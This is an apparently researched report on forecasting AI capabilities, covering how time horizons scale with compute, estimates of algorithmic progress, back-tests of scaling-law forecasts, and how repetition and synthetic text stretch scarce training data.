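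The theory can be tested on families of models, because models in a family share the same methods and differ only in compute. If the theory is right, a plot of horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should be a straight line, with the same slope for every family. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, estimating many of the horizons from test scores. They fitted one slope to 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of family and test. The fit had an R² of 0.906, where 1 would be perfect.

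The points levelled off at the top, possibly because Meta had trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, leaving the largest models short of data. Whitfill's team therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss under the Chinchilla law, and R² rose to 0.949. The fit is good but covers only two model families, and the team doesn't consider it decisive. Other theories are also consistent with a straight line.

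The fitted slope is about 0.45, so ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8. If the frontier model can do ten-hour tasks, a developer with a tenth of the compute and the same methods can do tasks of about three and a half hours. With the horizon doubling every seven months, that is a lag of 10 to 11 months, inside the range of 7 to 13 from the ECI. (The agreement is less impressive than it looks, since both figures rely partly on Llama 3.1 and on test scores.)

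The earlier lag figure assumes that the developer has the same methods as its competitors. In this model, a developer who couldn't learn from anyone else would have worse methods as well as less compute. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for q/p at OpenAI, for staff and chips combined. With a tenth of the staff and chips, a completely isolated developer's methods would be about nine times less efficient, and the lag would grow to nearly 21 months. Real developers read each other's papers, so most should have a lag between the two figures.

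For their main forecast, Whitfill's team used OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, which imply slower growth from about 2028. AI then reaches one-month tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029, as it would if the past trend continued. For one-month tasks at 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The delay is longer for harder targets because models reach the easier ones before the slowdown. When the team let γ shrink as compute grew, which the data weakly supported, the delay for one-week tasks increased from two years to seven.

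The weak point is the assumption of steady growth. At five points per doubling, the ECI's rise of 14 points a year means the horizon doubles about every four months, not every seven. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from February 2026, also observes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Compute for experiments may have grown faster, or methods may have improved for reasons not included in the model. If the faster pace continues, the forecast dates of 2029 and 2033 are both too late.

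### How fast do methods improve?

Because researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, they measure how fast ability rises, subtract the part that compute explains, and attribute the rest to better methods. Ho and colleagues, for example, used three Llama families to estimate how much ability rises with compute when methods stay the same. They then calculated that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about 6 each year. That factor is 4 if the relationship between compute and ability is estimated from Llama 2 alone, and 20 if it is estimated from Llama 3.1 alone.

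Other estimates differ partly because they measure different things. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), the standard reference, covers pretraining from 2012 to 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers only the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute, and it includes post-training. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds data and model size fixed.

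| Estimate | Yearly fall in the compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | |
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | 3× | |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 2–37× |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1–50× |
| Epoch AI's best guess, February 2026 | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI | | 16–60× |

For a country that is behind, MIRI's figure is arguably the relevant one, because it measures how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability falls. If that requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, a developer that stays at a tenth of the frontier's present compute would match today's frontier in about 25 months. At a factor of 16 it would take 10 months, and at 60 it would take under 7.

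Beren (2025) argues from experience in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that a large fraction of this progress comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. Epoch AI finds the argument persuasive, especially for synthetic data (text written by models) and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of BERT's training compute. If Beren is right, a country can't catch up just by reading papers, because developers publish their methods more readily than their data.

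### Do better methods help small developers as much as large ones?

Multiplying compute by A assumes that an algorithmic improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues dispute this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The standard estimate implies that pretraining became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but when they removed key innovations in small-scale experiments, they could account for a factor of less than 10. Other innovations in the literature added less than another factor of 10.

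They argue that much of the missing gain comes from innovations that help more as compute grows. They compared a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the curves to 10^23 operations gives a total efficiency gain of over 20,000-fold. Nearly all of it comes from switching to Transformers and from Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data.

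That is a long extrapolation, reaching more than five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments. The experiments also left out better data and later training. If progress came mainly from using more compute, it is hard to explain why capabilities kept improving when training compute grew little. Still, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider the evidence conclusive that past progress benefited large training runs more than small ones, as they write in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They cite Gundlach's team for a yearly gain of 1.5× at small scale and 2.5× at the frontier.

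Gundlach's team compared two quite different designs, while the optimizer experiments compared ways of training similar models. This may explain the apparent conflict between their results, since a better optimizer was roughly equivalent to a fixed multiple of compute. A small country's developers already use Transformers, so the switch to Transformers no longer puts them at a disadvantage. But they would lose out if the next big innovation also worked best at a scale they couldn't afford.

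### What if AI does the research?

Whitfill and colleagues assume that chips limit progress in methods and that researchers, human or AI, do not. But AI systems may soon do much of the research themselves. Better AI would then find better methods, which would produce better AI, and progress could speed up without more compute. The team accepts that its model holds at most "up to the point in time at which a software-only singularity kicks in", meaning a runaway improvement in methods alone.

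Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI progress is to sustaining its own acceleration. On their figures, research effort and the efficiency of methods have both tripled each year, so 1% more research effort goes with about 1% more efficiency. Each 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points, so gaining one point takes about 15% more efficiency (1/0.065 ≈ 15). Progress would therefore sustain its own acceleration if one extra ECI point made research at least 15% more productive.

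Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9% a point. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, but they expect the benefit per point to be rising.

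The forecast can go wrong well before the 15% threshold. Feedback that stayed at a constant strength below the threshold would make the horizon grow faster, but still in proportion to compute. If the feedback is getting stronger, a ratio fitted to 2018–2025 gives dates that are too late. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. Those models need chips too, so a country short of compute will also be short of automated researchers.

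## How accurate have forecasts from compute and data been?

A forecaster can check a method without waiting years for the outcome by running a back-test, which means fitting the formula only to older or smaller models, using it to predict the known results of newer or larger ones, and measuring the error. The forecaster then compares this error with that of a simpler method, usually a straight line fitted to past scores by release date. If the straight line is just as accurate, the compute figures have not improved the forecast.

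Back-tests somewhat overstate a method's accuracy, because the tester can look up how much compute the larger model used. In a real forecast, the forecaster has to guess that number too.

### One developer, one recipe

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss is the best-known success. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the training run began, by fitting a power law with a floor, L = aC^b + c, to models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The predicted loss on a body of OpenAI's own code, which it had kept out of the training data, was very close to the final figure.

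OpenAI also used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. Small models solve the hardest problems too rarely to show a trend, so leaving them out was reasonable, but forecasters most want to know about those problems.

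Meta's two-step forecast for its largest Llama 3 model extrapolated over four orders of magnitude of compute and was only slightly too low. The Delphi project's forecast was also close. In all three cases the developer controlled the training recipe and knew the compute budget, whereas someone forecasting another country's models from outside does neither.

### Many developers, many tests

Owen (2024), in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, back-tested forecasts on eleven model designs covering five orders of magnitude of compute. When he predicted scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, for models with ten times the compute, the average error was 6 percentage points for the benchmark's average score and 18 points for individual tasks. It is therefore much safer to forecast that a model will be about as good overall as last year's American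 leader than to forecast that it will be able to do a particular job.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice tests and found one reason that individual tests are hard to predict. Whether a model answers correctly depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong answers as well as the right one. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 40% and the other three options 20% each, it answers correctly. If one of the wrong options gets 45% instead, the model answers wrongly, although its probability for the right answer hasn't changed. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probabilities of particular wrong answers will change, and a scaling law for loss gives no information about them.

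Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 39% of cases. In the other cases, scores jumped suddenly, got worse with scale or followed no clear trend. Small changes to the setup, such as the text used to measure loss, could change the pattern completely. These results are compatible with Owen's error of 6 points, because errors on individual tasks partly cancel in an average.

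In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) back-tested six forecasting methods on 38 models. Some methods started from compute and others from release date. For their own forecasts, they chose a method that used release date instead of compute. It predicted a model's Elo rating (a score based on people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers) from its release date, and then predicted its test score from that rating.

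We can now check one of their predictions. They forecast that at the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and that simple agents would solve 54%. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the first figure was about six points too high. The second was much too low, since the best models were by then solving over 70% with a minimal agent program. They had warned that their method might be too conservative because it ignored the extra compute that newer models use when they answer.

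### How well does a straight line do?

Epoch AI's capability scores (ECI) for frontier models can also be used to test the rival approach. The table compares two lines with the ECI of later record-setting models. One extends Epoch AI's trend for frontier models without long reasoning past its end in February 2025. The other runs through the first six record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025.

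| Record-setting model | Actual ECI | Older trend, extended | Line through the first six reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 150.3 | 139.4 | 152.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 153.1 | 140.2 | 154.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 158.6 | 142.0 | 158.4 |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 162.5 | 143.7 | 162.0 |

The newer line is off by an average of one point, or about a month of progress, for the seven records set after August 2025. The older line is 19 points too low for Claude Fable 5 and wouldn't reach that model's score until 2029.

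The newer line's success is partly due to hindsight. Someone drawing it in August 2025 would have had to know to start it in September 2024, and would have had slightly different scores, because Epoch AI recalculates them as results come in. The line has also been less accurate since June 2026. In Epoch AI data downloaded on 1 September, no model had beaten Claude Fable 5, while the trend had risen to about 165. Records have been three months apart before, so this is weak evidence of a slowdown.

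### Three trends that sped up

Lines work until the trend changes, and three of the main measures of progress have changed speed since 2024.

| Measure | Earlier pace | Later pace |
|---|---|---|
| ECI of the frontier | 6 points a year | 14 points a year, since September 2024 |
| Time horizon | doubling every 7 months, 2019–2025 | doubling every 3.6 months, as of November 2026 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | falling by 0.022 a year | falling by 0.156 a year, since February 2026 |

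The time-horizon figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. On the original trend it would have been about seven hours by November 2026, but public models reached up to 27 hours, a level the original trend would have reached around the end of 2027.

Some of that difference could come from the measurement. The 27-hour figure is for new, harder tasks, and METR (2026) acknowledged after an earlier revision that a change of tasks slightly changes the quantity it estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time moved by less than 10%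 in every variation of the analysis, far too little to explain the difference between seven months and 3.6. METR may also have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

A forecast can also predict test results accurately but misjudge how well a model will do real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from ECI scores with those that OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times Google's. The tasks differ in more than messiness, so the exact ratios don't mean much. But a ministry would expect too much if it took "27 hours" to mean that a model could take over a day's work.

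*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the loss figures for 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to them. On the later line, loss falls further in six months than it had in the previous three years.

### The input that was missing in 2024

The ECI break coincides with the first reasoning models, and the most likely explanation is that forecasts left out an important input. Developers had begun to put much more compute into reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training program rewards good results. Pretraining compute doesn't include this, or the extra compute the models used when they answered.

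Capability scores for OpenAI's models have risen with little apparent change in pretraining loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. (Epoch AI's scores are 129 and 147.) Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 scores 27 points higher on the ECI. At the rates measured in Meta's model families, a gain that size would take between 60 and 2,400 times the compute. A forecaster who knew GPT-5.2's pretraining loss in advance and relied on the usual link from loss to ability would have predicted almost no progress.

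Some evidence suggests that the speed-up was largest in the areas that developers' new training targeted. In April 2026 Epoch AI checked four measures of capability for acceleration, and only the one based on WeirdML showed none. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. It also notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more compute for answers and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

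Forecasts may also have missed improvements in data quality. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of a public recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two multiply, the combined gain is about 1.9-fold a year, which is below most estimates for larger models. The experiments stopped at 10^19 operations, so they can't show gains that appear only at larger scale. Still, they support Beren's view that much apparent algorithmic progress comes from better data.

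### Does the 2026 fall in loss contradict the formula?

Scaling laws predict pretraining loss, so missing reinforcement learning can't explain the second break. Under a power law, the amount loss falls each year is proportional to the growth rate of effective compute and to the remaining reducible loss. If effective compute grows steadily, loss should therefore fall more slowly over time. For loss to fall seven times faster, the growth rate would have to rise at least sevenfold. If effective compute had been doubling every year, it would now have to double at least seven times a year, which is at least a 128-fold annual increase.

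That seems implausible as a lasting change, but much less so if OpenAI's earlier progress was unusually slow. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that this should be the default explanation. In gw's account, OpenAI failed for about two years to scale up its pretraining, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity at once. Averaged over the whole period since GPT-3.5, loss fell by about 0.05 a year, roughly double the earlier pace rather than seven times it. If gw is right, the fall in loss should soon slow again.

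The measurement may also exaggerate the break. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the measurement wasn't corrected for the change, it could have hidden some of the earlier progress. Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact. He doubts this, but notes that OpenAI describes the amount of test text as small.

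Methods that help more at larger scale, as Gundlach's team described, could also have contributed. A developer that scaled up after a long pause would benefit from several such methods at once, and its loss would fall faster than a curve fitted to its smaller models predicted.

The link between loss and ability failed here too, but in the opposite direction. Loss hardly moved while the ECI climbed through 2025. Then loss began falling seven times as fast, while the ECI stayed on its existing trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use a longer output, which matters for test scores but not for predicting the next token. METR proposed this in a research note, which it reviews less thoroughly than its full reports. Until someone tests the hypothesis, forecasters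 have no good way to predict capabilities from the 2026 drop in loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, made the broader point that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

### Has research itself sped up?

Breaks like these would also appear if methods improved faster because AI was doing part of the research. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR measured the acceleration on Anthropic's own version of the ECI and thought AI had probably driven much of it, but had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can check little of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted material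 had several plausible interpretations.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous writer's thread still running in late 2026, offers a simpler reading. Only OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement about doubled once, so Anthropic's speed-up may just reflect the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI made a year earlier. Epoch AI's scores fit this timing. Anthropic's best score rose 20 points in the 19 months to September 2025 and nearly 16 in the next eight months.

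The two explanations lead to different forecasts. A one-off change in training gives a steeper straight line, whereas AI that keeps making research faster should keep bending the line upwards. The public frontier was still straight in June 2026, which favours the one-off change. But companies' unreleased models may be ahead of the public frontier, and data that end in June wouldn't show a bend that began in the second half of 2026.

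### The slowdown that compute predicts

Whitfill and colleagues expected the time horizon to keep growing at its earlier rate until growth in compute slowed in about 2028. In OpenAI's data, compute for research and training had grown at nearly the same rate as the horizon, about 3.3-fold a year. Their model would produce a doubling time of 3.6 months only if compute grew about tenfold a year.

So the fitted ratio between the two growth rates has already failed. Whether slower growth in compute will slow progress is a separate claim, and nobody can test it until growth does slow. Whitfill's team also sketches a version of the model in which methods depend on research labour as well as chips:

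growth rate of A = (q/p) × [(1 − s) × growth rate of E + s × growth rate of labour]

A is still the gain from better methods and E the compute for experiments, while s is labour's share in producing new methods. If labour grows as fast as compute, the result is the same as before. If companies can add automated researchers faster than they add chips for experiments, methods improve faster than a forecast from compute alone would predict. Even then, a slowdown in chips would hold progress back because E would grow more slowly.

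The choice of model changes the forecast by years. If the horizon starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach one month of work (about 167 hours) in the autumn of 2027, whereas Whitfill's team gave dates of 2029 and 2033.

It also changes a country's estimated lag. For a developer with a tenth of the frontier's compute and the same methods, the estimate from time horizons falls from 10–11 months to just over five months at the current pace. That is below the range from the ECI, so the two estimates no longer agree.

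## What happens when training data runs short?

The calculations so far assume that a developer can find enough text to match its compute. In the earlier example, a run of 10^26 operations needed 16 trillion tokens, each used once. With a hundred times the compute, the best training set would be about 150 trillion tokens. A developer without that much text can repeat the text it has, change the training method so that the model learns more from it, or have a model write more.

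### How much public text is there?

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, Epoch AI, 2024) estimates the effective stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The effective stock excludes text too poor to train on and is adjusted upward because developers can train on good text more than once.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Google's index holds 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they estimated that the index contains 510 trillion tokens. Experiments with filtering suggested that developers could use between 10% and 40% of web text without making their models much worse. Training on the remaining text repeatedly multiplied its value by two to five. Middle values of about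 20% for the usable share and three for the gain from repetition give roughly 300 trillion tokens.

They then asked when a single training run would use the whole stock. The largest known training sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the largest would reach 300 trillion tokens in just under four years. Their full forecast, which also allowed for limits on the growth of compute, had a median of 2028 and an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. Because demand grows so fast, a tenfold error in the size of the stock would move the date by only 2.6 years.

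The date when training data runs out depends more on how far developers exceed the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter to get models that cost less to run. If frontier developers used five times that number, the stock of data would last until 2027. If they used a hundred times that number, it would have run out in 2025.

The same group's earlier forecast was much more pessimistic. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected high-quality text to run out before 2026, most likely in 2024, and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. They assumed that good training data was about half web text and half curated material such as books and scientific papers, which limited the supply to about 10 trillion tokens. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web text could produce better models than curated collections, which raised the estimate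 about fivefold. They also found that models can use the same text several times with little loss, which raised it by another factor of two to five.

As of late 2026, the period covered by the newer forecast has begun. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the stock the largest training runs use, because leading developers often keep the size of their training sets secret. The results show little sign of a shortage, since OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than before. Using up the stock wouldn't stop progress at once. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that developers could keep enlarging their models on a fixed 300 trillion tokens, and gain as much as they would from up to a hundred times more compute, before progress levelled off.

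The allowance for training on the same data more than once is probably the least certain part of the estimate. Without it, the stock is about 100 trillion tokens, and the forecast date is about 15 months earlier.

### What is repeated text worth?

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some of them for hundreds of passes. A model gains less from each further pass because it has already learned part of what the text contains. They assumed that each repetition is worth a fixed fraction of the one before, which leads to this formula:

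D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, so four passes means R = 3. D′ is the effective data, the number of fresh tokens that would have had the same value, and it replaces D in the Chinchilla law. The constant R*, fitted at 15.4, sets how quickly repeated text loses its value.

For the first few repetitions, D′ is close to the total number of tokens processed, so repeated text is almost as good as fresh text. As R grows, D′ approaches a ceiling of U × (1 + R*), or 16.4 times the unique tokens. For a developer with 100 billion unique tokens, the formula gives these values:

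| Passes | Tokens processed | Effective tokens | Value of the last pass, relative to fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion | 100% |
| 4 | 400 billion | 373 billion | 85% |
| 16 | 1,600 billion | 1,058 billion | 39% |
| 40 | 4,000 billion | 1,517 billion | 8% |
| No limit | | 1,639 billion | 0% |

For a model of a given size, 40 passes over the same data take ten times as much compute as four but give only about four times as much effective data. The effect on loss is smaller still. With the data exponent of 0.35 that Muennighoff's team used, even endless repetition would shrink the data term of the loss by only about 62% compared with a single pass.

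The experiments support the top rows of the table well. A model with 8.7 billion parameters, trained for four passes on 44 billion tokens, finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of the text with computer code and saw no decline in performance on language tasks. They concluded that a developer could double its data with code, make four passes, and do about as well as with eight times as much unique data.

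### When does repetition do harm?

Too many passes over the same data can make a model worse. In a run of 44 passes, the loss began rising partway through. The cause is overfitting, in which a model memorises details of its training text that don't help it predict other text. Muennighoff's formula doesn't include this effect and treats extra passes as useless at worst. Muennighoff and colleagues knew this and left out most runs with rising loss when they fitted the formula.

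Lovelace and colleagues corrected the formula in May 2026 by adding a penalty for overfitting. Its simplest version is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The data term now counts repeated tokens as if they were new, and the last term adds a penalty for repetition. P is a fitted constant. Each pass lowers the data term less than the previous one did, while the penalty keeps rising, so the loss eventually rises too. Larger models reach that point sooner because the penalty grows with N.

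They fitted the law to hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained for up to 16 passes over their data. In a more flexible version, doubling the number of repetitions more than doubled the penalty. Even the simple version fitted Muennighoff's published runs better than Muennighoff's formula did.

Lovelace's team also tested whether the law led to better decisions. They took 500 million unique tokens and a fixed compute budget, worked out the best model under each of three laws, and trained all three:

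| Law used to choose the model | Parameters | Passes | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, treating repeats as fresh | 0.7 billion | 10 | 3.02 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 0.95 billion | 7 | 2.96 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

Muennighoff's team advised developers to put most extra compute into more passes over the same data. Lovelace's team found that, beyond a certain budget, extra compute should go into a larger model instead, with fewer passes. They traced the disagreement to the Chinchilla constants, which Muennighoff's team had taken from another set of runs. With constants refitted to Muennighoff's own runs, the two analyses agreed.

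Developers can also reduce overfitting by strengthening weight decay, a setting that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step and so makes memorising harder. Raising it to ten times its usual strength reduced P by about 70%. Strong weight decay slightly raises the loss when a model sees each token only once, so it helps only when compute is plentiful and text is scarce.

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) explains why studies have disagreed about the best number of passes over the data. The harm from repetition depends on the number of extra passes divided by the unique tokens per parameter, which is the same R × N/U as in Lovelace's penalty. When Chai and Xiong kept the text fixed at 1 billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about four for one with 2 billion. When they increased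 the text in proportion to the model, the best number stayed near four on web text at every size. A country with a fixed archive therefore can't choose the number of passes using a small model and keep it for a large one.

The effect of repeating data also depends on the type of text and the order of training. Code tolerates less repetition than prose. Repeating each portion of the dataset several times in a row gives a much higher loss than going through the whole dataset several times, even though the model sees exactly the same tokens.

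### Spending compute to save data

Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford (2025) asked in *Pre-training under infinite compute* how good a model a developer could train with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. The question was practical because compute for pretraining was growing about fourfold a year, while web text was growing by only 3%.

"Pre-training under infinite compute" tested models trained on 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual settings, extra passes over the text and extra parameters lowered the loss for a while, and then the models overfitted. Weight decay up to 30 times the usual strength prevented this, and loss kept falling as the models grew. The second change was ensembling, which means averaging the predictions of several models trained separately on the same text. With both changes, the estimated loss was so low that the usual method would have needed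 5.17 times as much text to match it.

The figure of 5.17 is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models. The best ensemble the researchers trained had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, and it performed as if it had 3.75 times the data. One such model with strong weight decay performed as if it had 2.09 times the data. The advantage was about the same at every amount of text they tried, up to 1.6 billion tokens.

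Training the five models took roughly 10,000 times as much compute as a compute-optimal run on 200 million tokens, by the usual 6ND approximation. Running the result needn't take so much compute, because distilling an ensemble of eight models into a single small one kept 83% of the gain. Still, this approach suits a country with many chips and little text, and a country short of both would gain much less from it.

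Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, improved on strong weight decay by also training each model on a copy of the text with random tokens hidden, which makes it harder to rely on memorised details. They estimate that this was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique data, though it again required extra compute.

### One law for scarce compute and scarce data

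In experiments with models from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, Xu and colleagues found that when text was scarce, having less of it raised the loss more for larger models. The Chinchilla law misses this effect because it assumes that extra data helps a small model as much as a large one. Xu and colleagues proposed a law called SoftQ, in which size and data interact, and it predicted the losses of models left out of the fit better than the Chinchilla and Muennighoff laws did.

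Qin and colleagues joined the two cases in a different way. They kept Muennighoff's idea of effective data but let the ceiling vary:

R* = K × (U/N)^ρ × N^σ

K, ρ and σ are fitted constants. For repeated text, ρ and σ are both about −0.4, so the ceiling falls as models grow and as text becomes more plentiful. For a model with 600 million parameters and 20 unique tokens per parameter, the fitted constants imply that repetition can make the data worth at most about five times the unique tokens, compared with 16.4 times in Muennighoff's formula.

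A forecaster can use this law to work out what is holding a developer back. If further passes over the existing text would still lower the loss, the developer needs more compute. If they wouldn't, it needs new text, or a larger model if new text wouldn't help either. A government deciding whether to spend money on chips or on digitising its archives would want to know which of these applies.

Chai and Xiong raise a serious objection to laws of this kind. In these laws, a repeated token's value can't fall below zero, so training for more passes can never end with a higher loss than a single pass. About a quarter of their comparable runs did end higher. They also found that repeated text is worth more when a model trains on more tokens per parameter, whereas Qin's team had inferred the opposite from its fitted law. Chai and Xiong measured the value of repetition directly against runs on fresh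 text. This seems safer because small errors in a fitted law can greatly change the value it implies for a repeated token.

### Can AI-written text fill the gap?

AI models can generate enough text for training. By early 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. The value of such text depends on whether a model can learn anything from it that it couldn't learn from the human text used to train the model that generated it.

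In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues at Meta trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters to test synthetic training data. They had a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite web pages, either as clear prose or as questions and answers, and write textbook chapters from scratch. Mixing one third rewritten text with two thirds ordinary web text worked best. With large training sets, models trained on this mixture reached a given loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone.

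Rewritten text alone was no better than web text, and textbooks alone were notably worse. Using a generator with more than about 8 billion parameters didn't reliably help. The benefits also looked smaller for larger models.

Part of the gain may have come from cleaning the text. Kang's team compared the mixture with unfiltered web pages, and liken rewriting pages into clear prose to filtering them aggressively. Qin and colleagues started from a curated collection and got weaker results. In their experiments with 20 tokens per parameter, paraphrases beat repetition only for models below about 50 million parameters, and repetition was clearly better above 190 million. Extending their law suggests paraphrasing does almost nothing for models with 7 billion parameters or more.

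Rewriting appeals to a country with little text of its own because a foreign open-weight model can do it. But that model was trained on far more text, and some of what it learned may pass into the rewritten pages. If so, any gain is partly due to distillation and doesn't show that the country's own text was enough.

A more familiar worry is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models produce steadily more uniform and less realistic output. Kang's team saw no such decline with rewritten text, though they tested only one round of training. Mixtures with generated textbooks did show the pattern the theory predicts. Keeping human text in the mixture reduces the risk. Kim and colleagues trained a small model, then got better results from a new model of the same size trained on a mixture of the original text and the first model's output.

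Reinforcement learning is another way to reduce the need for human text. It requires problems and a way to check the answers, so a developer can produce training material without anyone writing it. AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess, Go and shogi, learned by playing against itself. Language models have also improved a great deal through reinforcement learning, even while their pretraining loss hardly changed.

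The method works best in mathematics, programming and games, where software can check the answers. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues thought it was unclear whether the benefit would extend to fields without easy checks. Reinforcement learning on language models also starts from a model that has already learned from human text, and practice on problems can't supply facts missing from that text, such as what a country's courts decided last year.

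### From small experiments to frontier models

Nearly all of these results come from models hundreds or thousands of times smaller than frontier ones. Kim's largest training set, for example, was a ten-thousandth of the 16 trillion tokens in the example at the start of this section. To see how much this matters, suppose that the developer in that example, with a model of one trillion parameters, has only 4 trillion unique tokens and makes four passes. How much higher is its loss than with 16 trillion fresh tokens? Here are the answers from three of the fitted laws, each with its own constants (the last assumes four bytes per token):

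| Law | Largest model in the fit | Added loss |
|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues, including their discount for oversized models | 9 billion parameters | 0.004 |
| Qin and colleagues | 0.6 billion | 0.018 |
| Chai and Xiong | 0.36 billion | 0.04 |

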